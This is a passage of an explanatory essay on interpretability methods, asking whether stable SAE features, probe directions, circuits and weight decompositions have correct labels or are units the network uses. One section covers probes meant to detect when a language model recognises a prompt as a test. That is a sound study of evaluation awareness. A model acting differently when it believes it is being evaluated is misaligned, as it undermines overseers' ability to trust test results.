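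Another control is to randomise part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs with decoder vectors fixed at random values, and others with decoder vectors that could move only slightly from random starting points. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on the accuracy of explanations (0.87 vs 0.90 for ordinary SAEs), on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 vs 0.72), and on making targeted edits to the model (0.73 vs 0.72).

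If two SAEs have fixed decoders and the same seed, their corresponding decoder vectors will have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, even if the SAEs are trained on completely different texts. This stability is uninformative because the vectors never depended on the data. Changing the seed would reveal the problem. The labels might still accurately describe when each feature is active, since the encoder can still learn.

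### Evaluation or benchmark format?

Researchers can also test a label against a specific alternative label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises a prompt as a test. Such probes learn to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but the two also differ in length and format.

The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the users' requests. To remove this difference, the study selected 1,076 prompts of each kind, closely matched in length. It then used rewritten prompts to separate format from style, for example by putting conversational content into the format of a benchmark question. Some rewrites still contained cues to their origin. Removing these cues raised the probe's confidence that the prompts were evaluations, which the paper takes as evidence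 that the probe responds to the format.

### Does the model encode cost or just the number?

A study of medical decisions shows how split-half consistency can help test a label. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. Each prompt also stated the cost of missing a patient who will develop the disease (a false negative) relative to that of flagging one who won't (a false positive), using one of 11 ratios from 20:1 to 1:20.

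If the model takes these costs into account, making false negatives more costly should push it towards "high", and making false positives more costly should push it towards "low". To find out how the models represent the size of the cost, Liu and colleagues computed two directions from the average activations under different prompts:

d_FN = mean at 20:1 − mean at 2:1

d_FP = mean at 1:20 − mean at 1:2

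The prompts differ both in the cost of a missed diagnosis and in whether they contain the number 20 or the number 2. Someone who had computed only the first direction could therefore label it "the cost of a missed diagnosis" or "larger number". The direction would be equally stable across patients whichever label was correct, because every patient appears with the same numbers.

The second direction helps distinguish between these two explanations. Its prompts use the same words and numbers in matching positions, but the larger number now applies to the other error. If the activations reflect the size of the number, the two directions should be nearly the same. If they reflect which error costs more, as the decision requires, the directions should be opposite, with a cosine near −1.

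To allow for sampling error, Liu and colleagues split the patients into halves, estimated the *same* direction from each half, and used the cosine between the two estimates as a ceiling. If the cosine between d_FN and d_FP is close to this ceiling, the data provide no evidence that the two directions differ.

In the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine stayed close to the ceiling for the first 30 layers. It then fell to around 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, so the later layers distinguish between the two kinds of cost to some extent. But the directions were far from opposite, and the part they shared accounted for 68% to 94% of the response to cost magnitude. Liu and colleagues also used the direction from one kind of error to rank the prompts for the other. If the cost label were right, the ranking should have been reversed. In every case, the direction instead tended to rank prompts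 with the larger number higher, with an AUC of 0.65 to 1.00. The AUC here is the probability that the prompt with the larger number ranks higher in a randomly chosen pair, so 0.5 is chance. The other three models showed broadly similar patterns.

The ceiling is slightly too low for this comparison. It comes from half of the patients, while d_FN and d_FP each come from all the patients in the training set. Because d_FN and d_FP use the same patients, their errors may also be correlated. Both factors could make the two directions look closer than they are. The effect is probably small, because each direction compares the same patients under two prompts, so most differences between patients cancel out.

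The models' answers also often depended on the size of the cost, regardless of which error it described. Liu and colleagues measured the change in the log-odds of answering "high" when a cost rose from 2 to 20. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the change was almost the same for false negatives (+0.268) and false positives (+0.272). Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording moved in the correct direction for both errors. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the cost sentence was paraphrased.

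"Larger number" isn't a complete label either. With the original wording, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answers in the right direction for both kinds of cost, so it must have combined the number with the type of error it applied to. The smaller part that differs between d_FN and d_FP may carry this information. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. They also recorded them only at the last token of the prompt, so the model may represent costs elsewhere too.

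### When instability counts against a label

Stability can't establish a label, but a lack of stability can undermine one. If a new sample of messages gives a very different direction, the researcher has no single direction to call "sentiment". For a difference of means, it is possible to say how much this matters. When the sampling errors are spread over many dimensions, the cosine between a half-sample direction v and the true direction for a property is approximately

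cos(v, property) ≈ √r × cos(μ, property)

where r is the split-half score. The first factor measures how well the sample estimates μ, and the second how well μ matches the label. In the message-length example, the first factor is 0.99 and the second is 0.32, so the direction is precise but mostly wrong. With the lowest score that Said and colleagues found for Yoruba, 0.101, the first factor is only about 0.32, so even if the messages differed only in sentiment, a direction from half of them would be a poor estimate of the sentiment direction. Test theory has the same limit: a test's correlation with any other quantity can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability.

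This argument applies only to the estimated direction, not to what the network encodes, and it doesn't extend to seed reproducibility. An SAE feature that doesn't reappear with a different seed can still have an accurate label, as does the feature for country names in Supreme Court citations.

### What varied inputs can exclude

Agreement between samples is much stronger evidence for a label if the researcher deliberately varies the samples. For example, a direction that depends on message length should change when the relationship between length and sentiment changes. If the direction stays the same, length can't account for much of it.

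To exclude length, the researcher has to remove or reverse the difference in average length between positive and negative messages. Varying message length overall isn't enough. Suppose positive messages average 20 words and negative ones 12 in the first half of the data, while the averages are 60 and 52 in the second. Messages in the second half are much longer, but positive messages still average eight words more than negative ones in both halves, so length can still be part of both directions.

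When one part of a direction reverses between two datasets and the rest stays the same, the cosine shows how large the reversed part is. If c is the cosine after correction for attenuation, then

share of squared magnitude that reverses = (1 − c)/2

In the message-length example, c is −0.8, which correctly gives length a share of 90%. If c had been 0.9, length could have accounted for only 5%. In the medical study, the number stays the same and the cost reverses, so a cosine of 0.8 would mean that about 10% of the direction encodes cost. The formula assumes the reversal is exact and nothing else changes, so these figures are only rough estimates for a real network.

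Different variations exclude different rival labels:

| What the researcher changes | Rival label this can exclude | Examples of what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A random half of the same dataset | None, only sampling error | Anything that differs between the groups throughout the dataset |
| Different topics in each half | Content specific to a few topics | Length or punctuation that goes with sentiment on every topic |
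| Length matched or reversed between the groups | Message length | Word choice, format and politeness |
| A dataset from another source | Habits of the first source's writers | Confounds that both sources share |
| Format and style varied separately | Whichever of the two the component does not follow | Other cues that survive the rewriting |
| The same numbers applied to the opposite cost | Size of the number | Other differences in how the prompt describes the two errors |
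| An untrained network | Patterns that need no learning | Confounds that the network has learned to represent |

The exclusion works only if the component stays the same, or changes as the proposed label predicts. Any other change leaves the label unsettled.

### Looking for rivals that nobody has named

The table covers only rivals that the researcher has thought of. A researcher can look for others by testing whether simple properties of the text predict the labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) did this for the 400 prompts on which it tested a probe. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained, without their order, predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.993. A classifier given only the prompt's length had an AUC of 0.595. Checking length alone would therefore have missed that the wording almost completely predicted the labels. On such a test set, a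 high score for the probe is weak evidence that its direction represents the intended concept.

The probe's mistakes can suggest more specific rival labels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies concept activation vectors, which often classify images accurately while relying on features that accompany the concept rather than on the concept itself. For comparison, it trains a misaligned vector on false positives, which are images the classifier wrongly assigns to the concept. If a vector for "striped" keeps selecting unstriped animals on grassland, for example, the researcher could test "grassland" as a rival label.

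A confound in the data doesn't always affect the component. In *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for representing concepts in language models, examples of one concept might contain signs of a related one, as with hedging and contrast. To check whether the probes relied on these signs, the paper masked the tokens most strongly associated with the related concept and tested the probes again. No concept showed a large drop in accuracy across models, and in some cases accuracy improved. The related concept's most typical words were therefore not the main reason these probes succeeded.

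## Does stability show that a component is a unit the network itself uses?

A correctly labelled component may not be a unit the network uses if other ways of dividing the network's activity fit equally well. An extraction method returns one of the equally good divisions, and its own rules determine which. If those rules always pick the same division, the component will be stable whether or not the network uses it.

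### Stability that comes from the method

A deterministic method run twice on the same data gives an agreement score of 1 for any network and any component. Using new inputs makes the test harder only if the inputs, rather than the method's rules, determine which component the method picks.

Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities that vary independently and by equal amounts. It writes the first along a = (1, 0) and the second along b = (0.6, 0.8). Any two directions in this plane can reconstruct the activations exactly, as long as they are not parallel, so reconstruction alone does not favour a and b. Principal component analysis (PCA) adds two rules: the first direction must have the largest possible variance, and the second must be perpendicular to it. With enough data, it returns

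p₁ = (0.89, 0.45) and p₂ = (0.45, −0.89)

The variance along p₁ is four times the variance along p₂, so PCA will find nearly the same pair in every large sample, but neither p₁ nor p₂ is one of the network's directions. p₁ has a cosine of 0.89 with both a and b, so it blends the two quantities equally, as the sentiment direction might blend warmth and satisfaction.

PCA's answer becomes unstable if the network's directions are perpendicular, because the variance is then the same in every direction of the plane and sampling noise determines which perpendicular pair PCA returns. In this example, PCA is stable only when its rule that components must be perpendicular does not fit the network.

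### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a large network, nobody can list all the components that would fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

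They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that gave the correct answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, while keeping the reading consistent from one layer to the next.

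A single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts activations above 0.3 as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.7. Both interpretations describe the neuron correctly, and the rest of the circuit may be compatible with either.

The second strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, the researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the neurons, and checks whether both give the same output. A match is perfect if the outputs agree for every such change.

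| What may not be unique | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits with no errors |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 536 consistent readings per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Perfect matches for both of the algorithms tested |
| The place where the network carries out an algorithm | 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms |

A stability test would not reveal any of this. A method that returned the smallest perfect circuit, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, would find the same one in every run. XOR has only four possible inputs, and any reasonably large half of the data contains all four, so split-half agreement would be perfect too. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for small circuits would solve the problem, because one extra node is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

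Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The interpretation counts are lower bounds because the search left out the largest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left the network with less unused capacity.

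These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. For example, adding a neuron that doesn't affect the output creates another perfect circuit but hardly changes the explanation. A two-input logic gate also has only four combinations of inputs, which place few constraints on an explanation. But the problem also occurs in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

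Language models are much larger and learn from far more varied data, which might rule out many alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports findings that suggest the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It also draws a comparison to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. Several valid circuits might therefore be separate mechanisms in the network or different descriptions of one mechanism. In the first case, a stable method may keep finding one genuine unit and missing the others.

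### A theorem about clustering

Statisticians met the same problem with clustering, which divides data points into groups. The k-means method, for example, places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The researcher has to choose k, and a popular approach is to cluster many samples and pick the k that gives the most stable result. The idea is that the wrong k forces the method to split or merge real groups, which it will do differently from one sample to the next.

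Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, showed that this reasoning can fail. They measured the disagreement between two clusterings as the probability that two random points are together in one and apart in the other. Their theorem covers methods that minimise an objective and whose solutions approach the best possible value as the sample grows. It has two parts:

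- If the objective has a single best solution for the source as a whole, the expected disagreement between two samples falls to zero.
- If it has several best solutions, and a symmetry of the data turns each of them into a different clustering, the disagreement does not fall to zero.

Neither part depends on whether the groups are real. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly between 0 and 1, which form no groups. For any k, there is only one best solution, which is to cut the interval into k equal pieces, so k-means is stable with two, three or twenty clusters.

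Another of their examples has two real groups, one spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other from 12 to 16. With k = 3, the method has to split one of them. Splitting the right group puts the centres at 2, 13 and 15, while splitting the left puts them at 1, 3 and 14. The average squared distance is 4/3 for a whole group and 1/3 for a split one. If each group contains half of the points, both solutions have the same cost:

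½ × 4/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 0.833

Two samples then split the same group only half the time, however large the samples are. This instability correctly suggests that three is the wrong number.

If the right group instead contains 51% of the points, splitting it gives a loss of 0.49 × 4/3 + 0.51 × 1/3 = 0.823, while splitting the left group gives 0.843. The best solution is now unique, so k = 3 becomes stable, although there are still only two groups. The small difference in loss matters only in large samples. By a rough calculation, the clusterings of two samples split the same group about half the time with 100 points per sample, about 83% of the time with 10,000, and almost always with 100,000. Collecting more data would therefore raise stability towards 1 for the wrong number of groups.

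### How far the theorem carries over

In practice, k-means starts from random centres and improves them step by step, so it often stops at a local optimum instead of the best solution. In her later overview, *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) therefore calls the finding that every k is stable an artefact of assuming that the method always finds the best solution. She distinguishes small shifts of one solution between samples, which she calls jittering, from jumps between different solutions, which mostly come from the random starts.

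The jumps can be informative about the groups. Suppose the data form two well-separated groups and the method starts with at least one centre in each. With two centres, it nearly always finds both groups. With three, it splits one group in about half the runs and the other group in the rest. Researchers have proved this for two bell-shaped groups on a line, and von Luxburg expects it to hold more widely. With too few centres, the result can be stable or unstable, depending on small details of the data.

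Some methods for extracting components behave like perfect k-means. The average of a set of vectors is the only vector that minimises the mean squared distance to them, so a difference of means and an averaged Jacobian always have unique targets, whether or not the network uses them. The high split-half scores of these methods in large samples are therefore almost no evidence for the unit claim. The unique solution also depends on the objective, which is why Saini and colleagues found different stable directions for different output targets.

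Circuits from an equal mixture of two sentence templates can be unstable for the same reason as the two equal groups.

SAEs are more like k-means as run in practice, because different seeds lead to different local optima. Seed reproducibility can therefore show something that split-half agreement between averages can't. The spare features in Song and colleagues' synthetic experiment varied between runs much as surplus cluster centres do. But the clustering results don't show that an unstable SAE has too many features. SAEs often have tens of thousands of features, while von Luxburg limits her conclusions to around ten clusters, not a hundred, and calls it "pretty useless" to ask whether a dataset contains 100 clusters or 105.

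### When agreement supports the assumptions

Stability is more informative when theory allows only one answer under certain assumptions. Independent runs must then agree unless an assumption is false or training fell short of the best solution. Song and colleagues make an argument of this kind for SAEs.

Agreement supports the assumptions more strongly when it would be unlikely if they were false. Suppose a researcher gives the assumptions a 50% chance of being true and expects agreement 95% of the time if they are. If agreement would occur only 30% of the time when they are false, observing it raises their probability to 76%. If the method's own rules would produce agreement 90% of the time even when the assumptions are false, the probability rises only to 51%.

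The main assumption of classical dictionary learning is low coherence, meaning that the features are nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think this is probably false for large language model activations. They describe recent work that makes it true by fine-tuning a language model together with an SAE whose features must be perpendicular. The features are then easier to recover reliably, but the fine-tuned model is a different network, so its features may not be units of the original.

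### Two prompts and seventy-seven pieces

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) use stability as a test of identifiability. They argue that if their method finds identifiable mechanisms, runs with different seeds should arrive at similar circuits.

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces of the form UVᵀ. Each piece measures how much of direction V is present in its input and adds that amount of direction U to the output. Training favors using as few pieces as possible for each input. It also requires the output to stay the same when any combination of inactive pieces is partly or completely removed, and it searches for the combinations that change the output most. This is a stricter test than running a circuit on its own, because a set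 of pieces fails if it works only when everything else is present or only when everything else is absent.

The targeted version explains only the inputs a researcher selects and puts the rest of each matrix into a single remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested it on a small four-block transformer with just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd".

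They ran the decomposition with two seeds and matched the pieces by the cosine similarity of their weights. The V directions were highly similar across the runs, and most U directions also agreed well, with the exceptions in the matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to. For comparison, complete decompositions of the same model had mean cosines of only 0.48 for U and 0.51 for V.

Part of the improvement may come from the narrower task. The targeted decomposition has 77 active pieces, while the same two prompts activate 1,708 pieces in the complete one. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the method can merge pieces from different mechanisms if those pieces are always active together on the chosen prompts. Merged pieces could be perfectly repeatable without being units that the network uses on other inputs. The choice of prompts therefore partly determines how finely the method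 divides the network, much as the choice of 15 features affected how finely Venhoff and colleagues divided reasoning into categories.

A second check changed the prompts. If the pieces correspond to real mechanisms, decomposing the two prompts together should give roughly the pieces for "numpy" combined with the pieces for "pandas". Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions: 18 only for "numpy", 19 only for "pandas", and 32 for both. This is better evidence than a new seed alone, because the claim that the pieces are units the network uses predicts how decompositions of different prompts should relate. But all three decompositions followed the same rules, so they could share any bias those rules introduce.

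The most direct evidence comes from an intervention on a larger, 12-block transformer. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of pieces, each pairing one specific to "numpy" with one specific to "pandas". Within each pair, they swapped the U directions and adjusted their sizes, but left the V directions unchanged. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The decomposition was not optimised for this, and they tried the swap only on these two pairs, so the successes were not selected from a larger set of attempts.

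Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that short, memorised completions are relatively easy to edit. They also list several reasons why two runs might differ. Some are failures, such as incomplete training or pieces that reproduce the output by a different computation. In other cases, a mechanism needs several pieces and only their sum matters, so two runs can divide it differently, just as two dictionaries can use rotated axes for the same space. The individual pieces are then not units, but the whole group might be.

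Runs can also agree and still omit a mechanism. If two mechanisms in a network do the same job, the method may keep one and leave the other in the remainder, since it favours fewer pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two separate ways, and the decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces. They found preliminary signs of the same problem when they decomposed the four-block transformer's processing of CSS, a language for styling web pages. Rerunning the method with new seeds might not reveal the problem, because every run favours fewer pieces.

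### Is uniqueness necessary?

A researcher may not need the one true decomposition. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Someone who wants to stop a model from completing "import numpy as" with "np" can use any decomposition that allows this without side effects. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same experimental predictions.

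They cite a dispute over a method that searches for directions corresponding to the variables of a candidate algorithm. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that intervening on such a direction can activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that normally has no effect on the output. The resulting explanation would misrepresent how the network works. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that its explanations still help people predict and control the network. Both sides may be right, because the critics are judging whether the network itself uses the direction, while the defenders are judging whether the explanation is useful.

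The pragmatic position avoids the unit claim but does not support it, and this matters when people use an explanation in new situations. Take two ways to compute XOR for inputs A and B:

1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
2. (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two algorithms give the same output for every input. But if damage to the network fixes the "A and B" step of the first algorithm at 0, the output becomes 1 when both inputs are 1. The second algorithm has no such step, so it doesn't predict this failure. Either algorithm is enough to predict what the intact network will do, but a researcher who wants to edit the network or know how it will fail also has to test the steps. Even those tests may not show which algorithm the network uses, since both algorithms in the exhaustive search passed every intervention test.

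### Agreement between methods with different preferences

If a method's rules can produce stability on their own, a researcher should repeat the extraction with a method that has different rules. Barez and colleagues recommend this for SAEs. Different types of SAE tend to produce different kinds of solution, so findings that hold across several types are stronger evidence than findings from one.

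In the PCA example, suppose the two quantities are rarely present at the same time. A sparse method should recover a and b, because most activation vectors lie along one or the other and need only one active feature. PCA would still return the blends p₁ and p₂. Each method might be perfectly stable, but their disagreement would show that at least one result depends on the method's objective. If a and b were perpendicular and had different variances, both methods would return the same two directions, even though PCA maximizes variance and the other method favors sparsity.

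The methods have to differ in a way that matters to the claim. Two SAEs trained to keep few features active may both merge a pair of concepts that usually occur together, because one feature for both keeps fewer features active than two. Methods that use the same inputs can also share a confound. Methods that identify the same region of activation space may still divide it differently, as with Choi and colleagues' beer-bottle features.

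### Separate tests for robustness and causal role

In their review of the field, Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation protocol that scores stability and causal validity separately, alongside three other qualities. For stability, researchers repeat the analysis under varied conditions and report which findings survive. For causal validity, they intervene on the component S and measure the model's performance M on the behaviour in question:

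necessity = 1 − M(without S) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(with only S intact) / M(intact model)

specificity = effect of removing S on this behaviour / total effect on this and other behaviours

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a sentiment task, 0.20 after a researcher removes the sentiment direction, and 0.60 when only that direction keeps its normal activations. Necessity and sufficiency are both 0.75. If removing the direction also lowers the scores on a politeness task and a punctuation task by 0.30 each, specificity is 0.60/1.20, or 0.5. Half of the measured effect is on tasks other than sentiment, which a researcher who tested only sentiment could easily miss. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing these results with those for random components of the same size, and swapping the component's activations between inputs to see whether the output changes accordingly.

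One of their stability measures compares the effect of an intervention across paraphrases of the same input, and equals 1 when the effect is always the same. A component whose removal lowers performance by 0.001 on every paraphrase would score 1, even though the model barely depends on it, so the two kinds of test need to be separate.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol has no agreed threshold for passing, that its scores could reasonably be defined in other ways, and that specificity depends on which other behaviours a researcher includes. Circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

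High scores on all of these tests could leave open whether the network uses the component as a unit. If the sentiment direction blends warmth and satisfaction, removing it affects both, so it may appear necessary, sufficient and specific to sentiment. A more direct test is to change the balance between the suspected parts. Suppose warmth and satisfaction have perpendicular directions w and s of equal length, and v points along w + s. Moving the activations along w − s raises warmth and lowers satisfaction, but leaves the amount of v unchanged. If later layers use only v to set the tone of the model's replies, that tone should stay the same. If the replies become warmer but less satisfied, those layers are using the two parts separately.

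To run this test, the researcher needs candidates for w and s, which can come from a second extraction method that divides v differently. If the tone doesn't change, that is evidence against that particular division, but v could still divide in other ways.
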